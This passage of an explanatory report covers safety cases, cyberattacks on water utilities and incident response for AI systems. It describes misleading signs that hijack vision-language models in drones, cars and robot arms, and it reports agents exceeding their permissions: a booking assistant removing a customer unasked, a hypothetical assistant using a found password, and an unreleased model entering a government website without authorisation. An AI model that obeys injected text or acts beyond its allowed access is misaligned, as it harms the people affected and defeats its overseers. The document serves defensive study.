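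For its most critical equipment, the nuclear industry asks for far higher reliability than anyone has shown for a neural network. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. Twenty years earlier, the figure for the Sizewell B power station had been one in ten million. Littlewood and Strigini found the change discouraging, because engineers had become no better at demonstrating that a system meets such targets. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of machine-learning models on common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand.

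The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began its AI guidance with systems that assist a person, which it calls Level 1. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the agency's concept paper as its first usable guidance for such systems. EASA extended the guidance in 2024 to Level 2, in which a person and an AI system work as a team, and opened a consultation on detailed specifications in November 2025. This sequence lets the agency gain experience with systems whose bad suggestions a pilot can still ignore.

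Mathematical proof has had some success in this field. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural network that advises unmanned aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions. Researchers used automated provers to verify that the network gives consistent alerts within defined regions. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that this description can be wrong. If a faulty sensor reports another aircraft in the wrong place, the network can give consistent advice that leads to a collision.

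Aviation regulators, too, can require a failure probability without getting evidence that it has been achieved. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrase the approach of DO-178B, the airborne software guidance of the time, as requiring a very low failure probability but accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody can prove that probability. Some engineers had called this description a caricature. Others accepted it but thought regulators were right to certify aircraft without such proof, since no one can provide it.

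### Paper safety

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the work as form-filling and left over 40% of the hazards open.

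Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format encourages this. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", partly to change what their writers look for. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

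AI safety cases have drawn the same complaint. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt holds that safety cases harm how developers think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that his criticism fits safety cases written just before release, which is how they think AI developers mostly use them. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because test aircraft didn't crash. On this view, the waterworks should begin its safety case before it buys the model, while it can still choose a smaller pump or decide not to buy.

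Starting a safety case early makes it more useful but doesn't remove the bias, because a team can be as attached to its design in the first month as in the last. Independent challenge addresses the bias more directly. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who verify a model to be more independent of its developers when the danger is greater, and to work in a separate organisation if necessary. Challengers also need access to the system and enough time to examine it, since a rushed review of a long document will mostly find superficial errors.

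### Doubts and stated confidence

A safety case can also state the main doubt about each claim and the response to it, as in the last column of the table for the dosing model. A reviewer can then see that the replayed readings included no drought, and can ask why the works still lets the model run in one. Unresolved doubts should stay in the document. If a case lists none, it is more likely that nobody looked for them than that the system is perfect.

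Littlewood and Strigini would go further and attach a probability to the claim itself. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that the trip fails on no more than 0.2% of demands, and think that if they are wrong, it fails on 2%. The chance of failure on the next demand is then up to

0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0029,

or 0.29%, which is above the limit. To get back under 0.2%, they could aim for a trip that fails on only 0.1% of demands, or collect enough evidence to reduce the remaining 5% of doubt. If being wrong meant that the trip never worked at all, the figure would be about 5%, and the doubt would matter far more than the 0.2%.

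The 95% figure is a judgement, and two engineers may give different figures. Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect reject such numbers for design faults as self-delusion. But an official who approves the system on an unqualified claim is in effect using 100%, which is certainly wrong.

Stating confidence separately also helps show why a simple trip is easier to trust. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good development practice is evidence that a program has no faults, not that it fails at some low rate. The trip's program only compares a reading with a limit, so engineers might reasonably be 99.9% sure that it has no faults. They could not be sure of this for the dosing model, which they know is wrong on some days.

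When the evidence cannot support the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three options: use the system with limited confidence, do not use it, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They want any decision to loosen the requirement to be an open political one about acceptable risk, so that nobody has to stretch the technical evidence to fit. An ambulance service could first run the ranking model for six months without showing dispatchers the results, and compare its rankings with theirs, at no risk to patients. If it then wanted to use the model with a requirement below 99%, it would have to say publicly how many more cardiac arrests it would accept being ranked too low, and what patients would get in return.

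## Cyberattacks that cause physical harm

The safety case for the waterworks relies on the claim that the dosing model, the alarm and the trip fail independently. This may be true when the cause is a sticking valve or tired staff, but an attacker can make all three fail at the same time. Some engineers therefore conclude that "If it's not secure, it's not safe", which is the subtitle of *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013).

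### Whether an insecure system can be safe

The argument behind this slogan has two premises:

1. An insecure system gives attackers a way to injure people.
2. Attackers will use it often enough to make the risk intolerable.

Since safety means tolerable risk, a system for which both premises are true is not safe.

The arithmetic of the safety case supports the first premise. Accidents already use up the whole allowance of 0.0001 poisonings a year. If an attacker can order a dangerous dose, silence the alarm and disable the trip, the alarm and the trip no longer reduce the risk. With s such attacks a year, the expected number of poisonings is

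0.0001 + s.

One attack in 1,000 years would raise it to 0.0011, eleven times the limit.

But an insecure system does not always let an attacker poison anyone. If the pump is too small to deliver a poisonous dose, even someone who controls every computer on the site cannot cause an overdose with it. The first premise therefore depends on what the equipment can physically do, as well as on who can access it.

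Another paper titled *Security-Informed Safety*, by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, on smart devices, repeats the slogan but adds the more modest claim that a safety demonstration is "incomplete and unconvincing unless it considers security". This claim is easier to defend, because the waterworks may be safe despite weak passwords, but its engineers can't know that until they have worked out what an attacker could do.

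### Attacks on plants and utilities

Attackers have targeted protective equipment with malware called Triton. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that they used it in August 2017 against the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical refinery. These controllers were the refinery's equivalent of the chlorine trip. Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* quotes the security firm FireEye, which judged with "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut down the plant by mistake. If they had disabled the safety controllers unnoticed, an ordinary fault could later have caused a disaster.

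The attack on a dam in Bremanger, Norway, shows that a breach of an insecure system does not always cause physical harm. On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a valve at the dam and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours, according to ArcticToday. That is about 7 million litres. DNV's *Safeguarding society’s digital backbone* reports that they got in through a weak password. Nobody was hurt, and the flow did not endanger the surrounding area, according to SecurityWeek. Norway's security police blamed Russian hackers, an accusation the Russian embassy called unfounded.

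In 2024, attackers changed the water pressure at the Tureby-Alkestrup waterworks in Denmark, which burst pipes and left hundreds of homes without water, according to DNV. Fortune (2026) reports that Danish officials attributed a "destructive attack" on a water company that year to a pro-Russian group.

The best-known water case may not have been an attack. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had raised the setting for lye, a corrosive chemical used in water treatment. *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (Route Fifty, 2023) reports that the setting rose from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator reversed the change at once, and the city manager, Al Braithwaite, said alarms would have caught it anyway, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2021). Two years later, Braithwaite called the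 episode a "non-event" that the same operator had probably caused by mistake. The FBI then said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack, Bay News 9 (2023) reports.

The Oldsmar incident should therefore not count as evidence of how often attacks occur. It is still useful to safety engineers because the software apparently accepted a setting 111 times the normal one. A fixed upper limit would have blocked that setting whether a hacker or a careless employee entered it.

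The largest recent campaign hit American water systems. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that attackers disrupted control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that Michigan disclosed attacks on nine more. According to a notice by the FBI and EPA, the US environmental regulator, the campaign affected utilities in at least seven states.

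The attackers took over programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, which the utilities had left reachable from the internet. They locked operators out by changing addresses and passwords. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes and that some utilities told customers to boil their water.

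Most of the utilities kept running under manual control. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, staff in the town of Braham restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, and the water tower usually holds enough water for two days. Officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe. In August, two groups linked to Iran claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack, but investigators had not confirmed who was behind it.

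The FBI, CISA and other US agencies had warned of a more dangerous kind of attack in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), last updated four days before the Minnesota attack. Mondaq reports that in the activity the advisory covers, attackers falsified operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. At the waterworks, this would disable both the alarm and the automatic shutdown.

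These cases support the first premise for some plants, but the second is harder to judge. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*. If no attack poisoned anyone at any of them for a year, the 3/n rule would put the average rate below one poisoning in about 50,000 years of operation, well within the limit for the waterworks. But the average is a poor guide to the risk at a waterworks with exposed controllers and a powerful pump. The estimate is also valid for next year only if next year resembles this one, but the people who locked operators out in July could decide to do something worse.

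Accounts of all these incidents describe conventional control equipment, and none mentions AI. But CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that adding AI to a plant can create new attack paths reachable from the internet. A supplier that maintains a dosing model remotely would need a connection to the plant, which attackers might also use.

### Signs that misdirect machines

Some experimental robots, drones and cars decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. An attacker may not need a network connection to target these machines, because a sign in front of the camera can act as an indirect prompt injection. Anyone can see and read the sign, unlike most adversarial examples for image classifiers.

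*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5. In one task, a drone had to choose an empty roof for an emergency landing while a sign directed it to a crowded one. In another, the drone had to find a police car, and the attacker had labelled a different car. A driving system had to choose a safe action in a street scene, and a small robot car had to stop for an obstacle. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

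| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choose a driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the first three rows, the researchers tested the signs on images they had not used to design them, so the attack did not depend on one exact view. In the columns without a sign, InternVL chose the attacker's driving action in a third of cases, which would rule it out for driving even if nobody attacked it.

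GPT-4o sometimes identified the danger but still went ahead. In one answer about the robot car, it mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that doing so was safe.

The experiments did not fully reproduce real conditions. The drone pictures came from simulators, and the researchers added the signs to existing street photographs digitally. Only the robot-car test used printed signs, and there the researchers scored the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera. They also assumed the attacker knew the system's instructions. In simulated flights, where the drone's view changed as it moved, the drone landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with the sign and in none without it.

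Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested whether paper notes on a robot arm's workbench could mislead the AI models directing it to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into three baskets. They combined 20 misleading notes and one harmless one with three layouts and three wordings of the task, and ran each combination ten times on three models, for a total of 5,670 trials. The misleading notes caused the intended errors in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused those errors.

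Notes worded as orders from an authority worked best on GPT-4o and Gemini, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Stating the sorting rule made all three models more vulnerable overall, apparently because it gave the notes a rule to replace. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation, so the attacks worked because the model accepted the note's authority. The researchers scored only the plans that the models wrote after seeing a photograph, and the arm never moved.

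They also tried three defences. The figures are the remaining success rates of the attacks.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Have the model check its plan in a separate query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all text before the model sees the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text worked every time, but a hospital robot that has to read medicine labels could not use this defence. Neither could a self-driving bus, which has to obey road signs while ignoring instructions on billboards. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes tests on edited street scenes in which an unprotected model followed a billboard's instruction to turn right but drove past a real "Road Closed" sign.

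Newer language models resist injected text in documents and web pages much better than GPT-4o's generation did, but neither of the two larger studies tested whether they also resist text on signs. A transport authority can get stronger protection from a monitor that cannot process text. The LiDAR program that stops a car before a large obstacle would have stopped the robot car regardless of the sign's text. It would help the drone less, because the drone has to distinguish a safe roof from a crowded one.

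### Where the two requirements conflict

NIST's rule that no security measure may impair safety does not settle every conflict, because leaving a measure out can impair safety too.

Suppose the supplier of the trip's controller discovers a flaw that lets an outsider disable it. The patch changes software that the engineers have already approved, so they must analyse the change and repeat the affected tests, which may take weeks. Until they install the patch, the trip is open to attack. Engineers commonly block access to the flaw at once, for example by disconnecting the controller from the network, then test the patch on a spare controller and install it at the next planned shutdown. Patching is easier if the trip has its own small controller, because routine patches to the operators' screens then don't affect it.

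Doors present a similar problem. If the lock on the chlorine store opens when the power fails, staff can escape from a leak, but a thief can get in by cutting the power. If it stays locked, it keeps the thief out but may trap the staff. Builders usually solve this by fitting a mechanical bar that always opens the door from the inside. The outside stays locked, and firefighters get in with an emergency key.

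A login can delay an operator who needs to stop a chlorine overdose, so engineers can require one for some actions and not others. Anyone in the control room can press a wired stop button without logging in, because the room's locked door protects the button, but raising the chlorine limit requires a password and perhaps a second person. Hospitals use "break-glass" access for patient records that doctors may need in an emergency. A doctor can open a restricted record immediately, and the hospital reviews the access afterwards. This suits an ambulance control room but not the benefits office, where a later review can't undo the disclosure of a secret address.

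The stop button is a good solution only if stopping is safe. The University of York points out that an attacker could choose when to trigger a vehicle's emergency brake, such as when it is in the middle of a junction. At the waterworks, an attacker who repeatedly set off the trip could leave the water without disinfectant. Engineers therefore have to prevent attackers from falsely triggering a safety function as well as from disabling it.

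### Zones and security levels

Under IEC 62443, the main family of standards for the security of industrial control systems, engineers first divide a site into zones of equipment with similar security needs. They must also identify and protect every connection between zones, called a "conduit". The waterworks might put its office computers, operators' screens, pump controllers and safety trip in four separate zones. The standard calls for separating safety equipment from other equipment. If that is impossible, the whole shared zone must be treated as safety-related.

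Engineers then choose a target security level for each zone, according to the attacker it should withstand.

| Level | What the zone should withstand | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | A clerk opens the wrong control screen |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and general skills | Someone tries default passwords on controllers found online |
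| SL 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | A criminal group rewrites the pump controller's program |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation | A state agency writes malware for the trip's particular controller |

These levels measure something different from the safety integrity levels they resemble. SIL 2 limits how often a function may fail, but SL 2 describes an attacker and gives no probability, so the waterworks cannot multiply the two. A trip that meets SIL 2 may still have no protection against a stranger who has its default password.

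IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, explains how to use IEC 62443 and IEC 61508 together. It has three guiding principles: security measures should protect the safety functions from attack, safety measures should not weaken security, and neither should stop the other from working. Security specialists first establish a protected environment, and safety engineers then assess the safety functions assuming that it stays protected. Each profession can keep its own methods, but the safety assessment depends on the security assessment, so a newly discovered security flaw should reopen both.

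Zones do little against a misleading sign. It reaches the model through the camera, which has to let in light from everywhere.

### Hazard analysis with attackers in it

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the harm instead of the network. It extends Leveson's earlier method for analysing accidents. For the dosing model, it could go as follows:

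1. Name the losses to prevent, such as the poisoning of customers, and the hazard that leads to them, too much chlorine entering the supply.
2. Draw who or what controls what. The sensor informs the model, the model sets a target for the controller, the controller drives the pump, and operators can override the target.
3. List the commands that would be dangerous if somebody gave them, omitted them, gave them at the wrong time or kept them up for too long. One is a rise in the target while chlorine is already high.
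4. Work out how each could come about, by accident or on purpose. The sensor may have drifted, or someone may have falsified its readings, altered the model or frozen the operators' screen.
5. Change the design so that none of these causes leads to the loss.

The engineers don't have to estimate how often attackers will strike, which they could not do reliably. One remedy may also deal with several causes. For example, a fixed limit on the dose protects against drift, hackers and typing errors, and would have worked at Oldsmar.

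The method also suits systems without machinery. In the ambulance control room, the dangerous omission is failing to send a crew in time. A ranking error could cause this, and so could an attacker who floods the line with false reports of heart attacks. The method's main weakness is that it produces a long list of scenarios without probabilities, so a small works still has to judge which to deal with first. It can also miss an attack that nobody doing the analysis thinks of.

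### Letting data out but not attackers in

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems standing access to the plant's network. The waterworks could copy its readings every minute to an outside server, where a model predicts when the pumps will need maintenance. For stronger protection, it could send the readings through a data diode, a device with a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, so that nothing can travel back. Someone who took over the outside server could then steal the readings or falsify the predictions, but could not use the link to reach the pumps.

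This one-way link works for a model that only gives advice. The dosing model has to send a target back to the controller every few minutes, so it would not work over such a link from outside the plant network. The plant can either run the model on a computer inside the network, or let in a single number and have a separate device reject anything outside a fixed range. An attacker could still choose a bad dose within that range, but could not use that channel to reprogram the controller or silence the alarm.

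Isolation has drawbacks, especially for small utilities. Homeland Security News Wire explains that remote connections let a few employees watch distant pumps and let suppliers diagnose faults without travelling. A utility that removes these connections needs more staff or must accept slower repairs. On 28 July 2026, CISA and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts published advice on isolating vital systems, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). They want operators to be ready to cut the connections and keep essential services running, by hand or through an alternative control system. A utility could therefore keep its remote access on ordinary days, provided its staff practise working without it.

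A dosing model inside an isolated network still needs occasional updates. A technician may bring them in on a laptop or memory stick, which can carry malware past the data diode.

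## Updates, monitoring and incidents after deployment

When a technician brings a new version of the dosing model into the waterworks, nobody has approved that version, even if the memory stick is free of malware. The engineers based their safety case on tests of the old one. Any approval, including a security authorisation, covers a particular system used in a particular way under particular conditions, and it is no longer reliable when any of these changes.

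After deployment, the supplier may retrain or replace the model. Conditions may change, for example when a drought alters the river water or parliament changes a benefit rule. Staff may also find a new use for the system. If caseworkers allowed to use the assistant to summarise letters start asking it which claimants look dishonest, they are using the same software for a purpose that nobody has tested.

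An AI agent can also gain more access than was approved. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls this "authority drift". Developers connect the agent to new tools, it inherits the access of the systems it joins, and nobody removes any. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of an AI sales agent and used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky works for a security company that stands to gain from such worries, but the remedy takes little work. Every few months, the benefits office can compare what its assistant can open with what the official approved.

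### Fixed versions and regression tests

The office can ask its supplier to keep providing the exact version it tested, and to give several months' notice before withdrawing it. This only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. Keeping a model unchanged also gives attackers longer to find wordings that work against it. The office also has to keep a fixed copy of its own standing instructions, tools and reference documents, since a change to any of these can alter the assistant's behaviour.

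Before switching versions, staff can run a regression test, in which they give both versions the same cases and look for any that only the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version handles 960 of 1,000 past letters correctly and the new one 970. The new version may have corrected 25 errors and introduced 15. If most of those 15 letters come from people who have fled a violent partner, the office should keep the old version for now. A language model's wording varies between runs, so staff should run each letter several times and compare facts such as the amount, the deadline and the recipient.

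The authorising official can also decide in advance which changes must come back to her.

| Change to the benefits assistant | Response |
|---|---|
| New wording in its standing instructions | Staff repeat the regression test |
| New version of the same model | Staff repeat the regression and prompt injection tests, and the head of security signs off |
| New tool, data source or group of users | The official decides again |
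| New purpose, such as looking for fraud | The office starts a new approval |
| A serious incident or a drift alarm | Staff suspend the affected use until the official has reviewed it |

### Changes agreed in advance

If every retraining needed a full approval, the waterworks would probably update its model too rarely or start to skip the procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with this through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new application.

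A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA has no authority over waterworks, but the works could agree a similar plan with its own regulator:

1. Description. The supplier may retrain the model on new readings from the same sensors up to four times a year. It may not add a sensor, let the model set targets outside the usual 1.5 to 2 milligrams per litre, or let it run in kinds of water that the approval excludes.
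2. Protocol. Engineers replay six years of readings that the supplier has never seen. The new version must not ask for a dangerous dose, and its target may differ from the old version's by more than 0.2 on at most 1% of days. It then runs beside the old version for two weeks without controlling the pump.
3. Impact assessment. Retraining should improve doses in unusual weather but could make ordinary doses worse. The replay tests for this, and engineers keep the old version so that they can return to it within minutes.

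Suppose the supplier retrains the model after a hot summer. In the replay, the new version never outputs a dangerous dose, but its target differs from the old version's by more than 0.2 on 31 of the 2,190 days, above the limit of about 22. The engineers find that all 31 days were warm. Chlorine breaks down faster in warm water, so the new targets may well be better. The update still needs full approval, because the limit only determines who makes the decision.

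The plan has a loophole if engineers compare each version only with the one before it. Eight updates that each raise the target on warm days by 0.05 would all pass, but together they would raise it by 0.4 in two years. Engineers should therefore also compare each new version with the one the regulator originally approved.

Such plans suit the dosing model because its inputs and output stay the same. The benefits office could hardly write the description of changes, because the supplier of a large language model may change many things at once without saying what they are. The office can still agree in advance on the tests that a new version must pass.

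### Setting a drift alarm

A model can also become less accurate between updates, so the waterworks has to watch for drift. Suppose a separate sensor measures the chlorine in the water each day, and an engineer subtracts the model's target level from the measurement. Normally the difference varies randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 milligrams per litre. Then the model drifts, and the water contains on average 0.1 milligrams per litre too much chlorine.

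If the alarm goes off whenever the difference exceeds 0.2, it does so on 2.3% of ordinary days, or about eight times a year. After the drift, it goes off on 16% of days, so the engineers wait about six days on average for an alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.3 nearly eliminates false alarms but delays detection. The engineers could instead use a weekly average, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1/√7, or about 0.04, because random differences partly cancel out.

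| Alarm rule | False alarms | Average time to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|
| One day above 0.2 | 8 a year | 6 days |
| One day above 0.3 | 1 in 2 years | 44 days |
| One week's average above 0.1 | 1 in 5 years | 2 weeks |

For this drift, the weekly average does better than the 0.3 rule in both respects, but it is slower to reveal a sudden fault. If the water contained 0.5 too much one morning, the 0.3 rule would almost certainly catch it that day, while the weekly average might not until the end of the week. The works can use both rules.

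These figures are based on the assumption that each day's difference is independent of the next. If a warm spell affects the readings for a week, the weekly averages will vary more and cause more false alarms. Engineers can check this by applying each rule to past readings before they choose one. They can also wait two weeks for this alarm, because water with 0.1 too much chlorine is still far below the limit of 4.

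### When the correct answer comes late or never

The waterworks learns the true chlorine level within minutes, but an ambulance service may wait weeks for a hospital to report what was wrong with a patient. Suppose the control room handles about 200 cardiac arrests in ten weeks, and the share that the model ranks too low rises from 1% to 3%, which raises the expected number of errors from two to six. An alarm set to go off at five errors would do so falsely in about 5% of ordinary ten-week periods and would miss the change nearly 30% of the time. If hospital reports take another four weeks, the service will learn of the problem after more than three months at best. By then, the model will have ranked about six more patients too low than it would have at the old error rate.

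Supervisors can look for earlier signs, such as how often dispatchers override the model's order. A rise in overrides may mean that the model has got worse, or that a new dispatcher is more cautious. A fall is also ambiguous, because dispatchers who have come to trust the model too much override it less.

The benefits office may never learn the correct answer, because a claimant who wrongly loses a payment may not appeal, especially if she is ill or reads poorly. Complaints are therefore a biased sample of errors. The office can instead have experienced caseworkers redo a random sample of letters without seeing the assistant's drafts. By the 3/n rule, a sample of 150 without a mistake would only suggest an error rate below 2%. Random samples often miss rare errors, so the office should also check more of the letters where a mistake would be dangerous.

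### Kinds of incident

A worn sensor, a badly trained model or somebody tampering with the readings can set off a drift alarm. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into unintentional ones, such as data drift and user error, and intentional ones, such as data poisoning. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that AI can have different roles in an incident, including the victim and a tool for deceiving people.

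AI agents do not fit easily into either scheme, because they can break rules on their own. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security centre drew attention to an AI assistant that had been asked to book gym classes. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, both without its user's approval. It could not undo the removal.

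On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices that call such events "control incidents". As the National Law Review explains, a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on their task or its arrangements for human oversight. These limits may be implicit, so a booking assistant need not be told to leave other customers' places alone. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident, for example if the benefits assistant tried to open a restricted file and the database refused.

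According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by a deliberate backdoor in the model. For example, if an assistant reveals somebody's bank details because of an instruction hidden in a letter, the action was instructed, though not by the office.

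Many failures in public services are neither cybersecurity incidents nor control incidents. A dosing model that adds too much chlorine in a drought has no attacker and has broken no rule about its task. NIST may cover such cases in a second part of its revised incident-response guide, on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, MeriTalk reports. Until then, a public body could use categories such as these:

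| Kind of incident | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack on an AI system | A letter with a hidden instruction makes the assistant reveal bank details |
| Attack using AI | A criminal has a language model write letters in claimants' names |
| Control incident | The assistant cannot open a file, so it finds a manager's password in an email and uses it |
| Malfunction | The dosing model misjudges drought water |
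| Misuse by staff | A caseworker has the assistant look up a neighbour |

### When nobody knows the cause

Suppose the benefits office discovers on Monday that its assistant opened 500 case files overnight, although it had only 40 letters to process. If a hidden instruction in one of the letters caused this, or a thief used the assistant's stolen login, it would be a cybersecurity incident. If the assistant went looking for similar cases without being told to, it would be a control incident. If a manager had changed its instructions on Friday to "check all related files", it would be neither.

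Staff could try to reproduce the behaviour by processing the same letters again, but language models can behave differently each time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems that investigators face. If a letter triggers the behaviour 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it will not appear in twenty repetitions. Searching the letters for suspicious text may also be inconclusive, since the instructions in the EchoLeak email looked like ordinary business writing. An action caused by a backdoor in the model would look just like one the assistant took by itself.

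The office can therefore call the event a control incident only after ruling out an attacker, which it may never be able to do. It doesn't need to decide between the two explanations in the first few hours. It should suspend the assistant's account, cancel any passwords the assistant could have seen, and preserve the letters, the logs and the exact version of the model. It can record the cause as unknown and tell everyone who would need to know under either explanation.

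Distinguishing a prompt injection from a control incident becomes useful later because the remedies differ. Staff would look for similar letters after a prompt injection, whereas a control incident would make them worry about every other copy of the assistant, because the same model could do the same thing in another office.

### The October practices

The agencies wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train and test powerful agents, especially unreleased ones with fewer safeguards, but public bodies that use agents can adopt some of these practices.

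| Stage | Practices | What a benefits office could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Limit which outside addresses the assistant can contact, and hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors | Plant a fake case file that no honest task would require |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence; 6. Stop the activity | Keep records of actions that the system refused |
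| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Inform the public | Share the timeline with anyone whose system the assistant entered |

The agencies expect agents to frequently find gaps in the controls on them. They advise operators to make logs and monitors inaccessible to the agents, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on a monitor. If an operator uses an AI model to analyse an incident, people should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should check the analysis, because models from the same family might share the fault.

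Senior leaders should decide whether to restart. The practices ask them to write down the remaining risk they accept, as an authorising official does.

### Containing an attack in minutes

On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about attackers who use AI agents to break into networks. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA has dealt with numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, though CISA did not say how many. The attackers use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses but work faster and against more targets.

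CISA recommends keeping logs on a separate, protected system. It also wants organisations to name in advance the people who may contain an attack, and to practise doing so. Eddy (2026) highlights the same advance authorisation in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Authorising people in advance matters because an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline "can still take an hour", as Florian Roth, a researcher at the security firm Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security (*ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026). An intruder's agent that copies one case file every two seconds would copy 1,800 files in that hour, but only 60 if a night-shift technician could disconnect the database within two minutes.

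The software could disconnect the AI system even sooner, but then an attacker could shut down the service by setting off the alarm. This matters little for the dosing model at the waterworks, because the conventional controller takes over. An ambulance control room would need either a person to decide whether to disconnect the system or a tested way of working without it.

Containment can also be too broad or too narrow. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend far more than they need to if they cannot tell how far an incident has spread. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. The benefits office should therefore keep a list of every account and tool its assistant can use, so that staff can revoke its access to all of them at once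 and leave the rest of the service running.

### The Medicare portal

An incident cannot be contained until somebody knows about it. In June 2026, an AI agent got into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agency learned of this nearly three months later. The agent was an unreleased model that the American company OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation.

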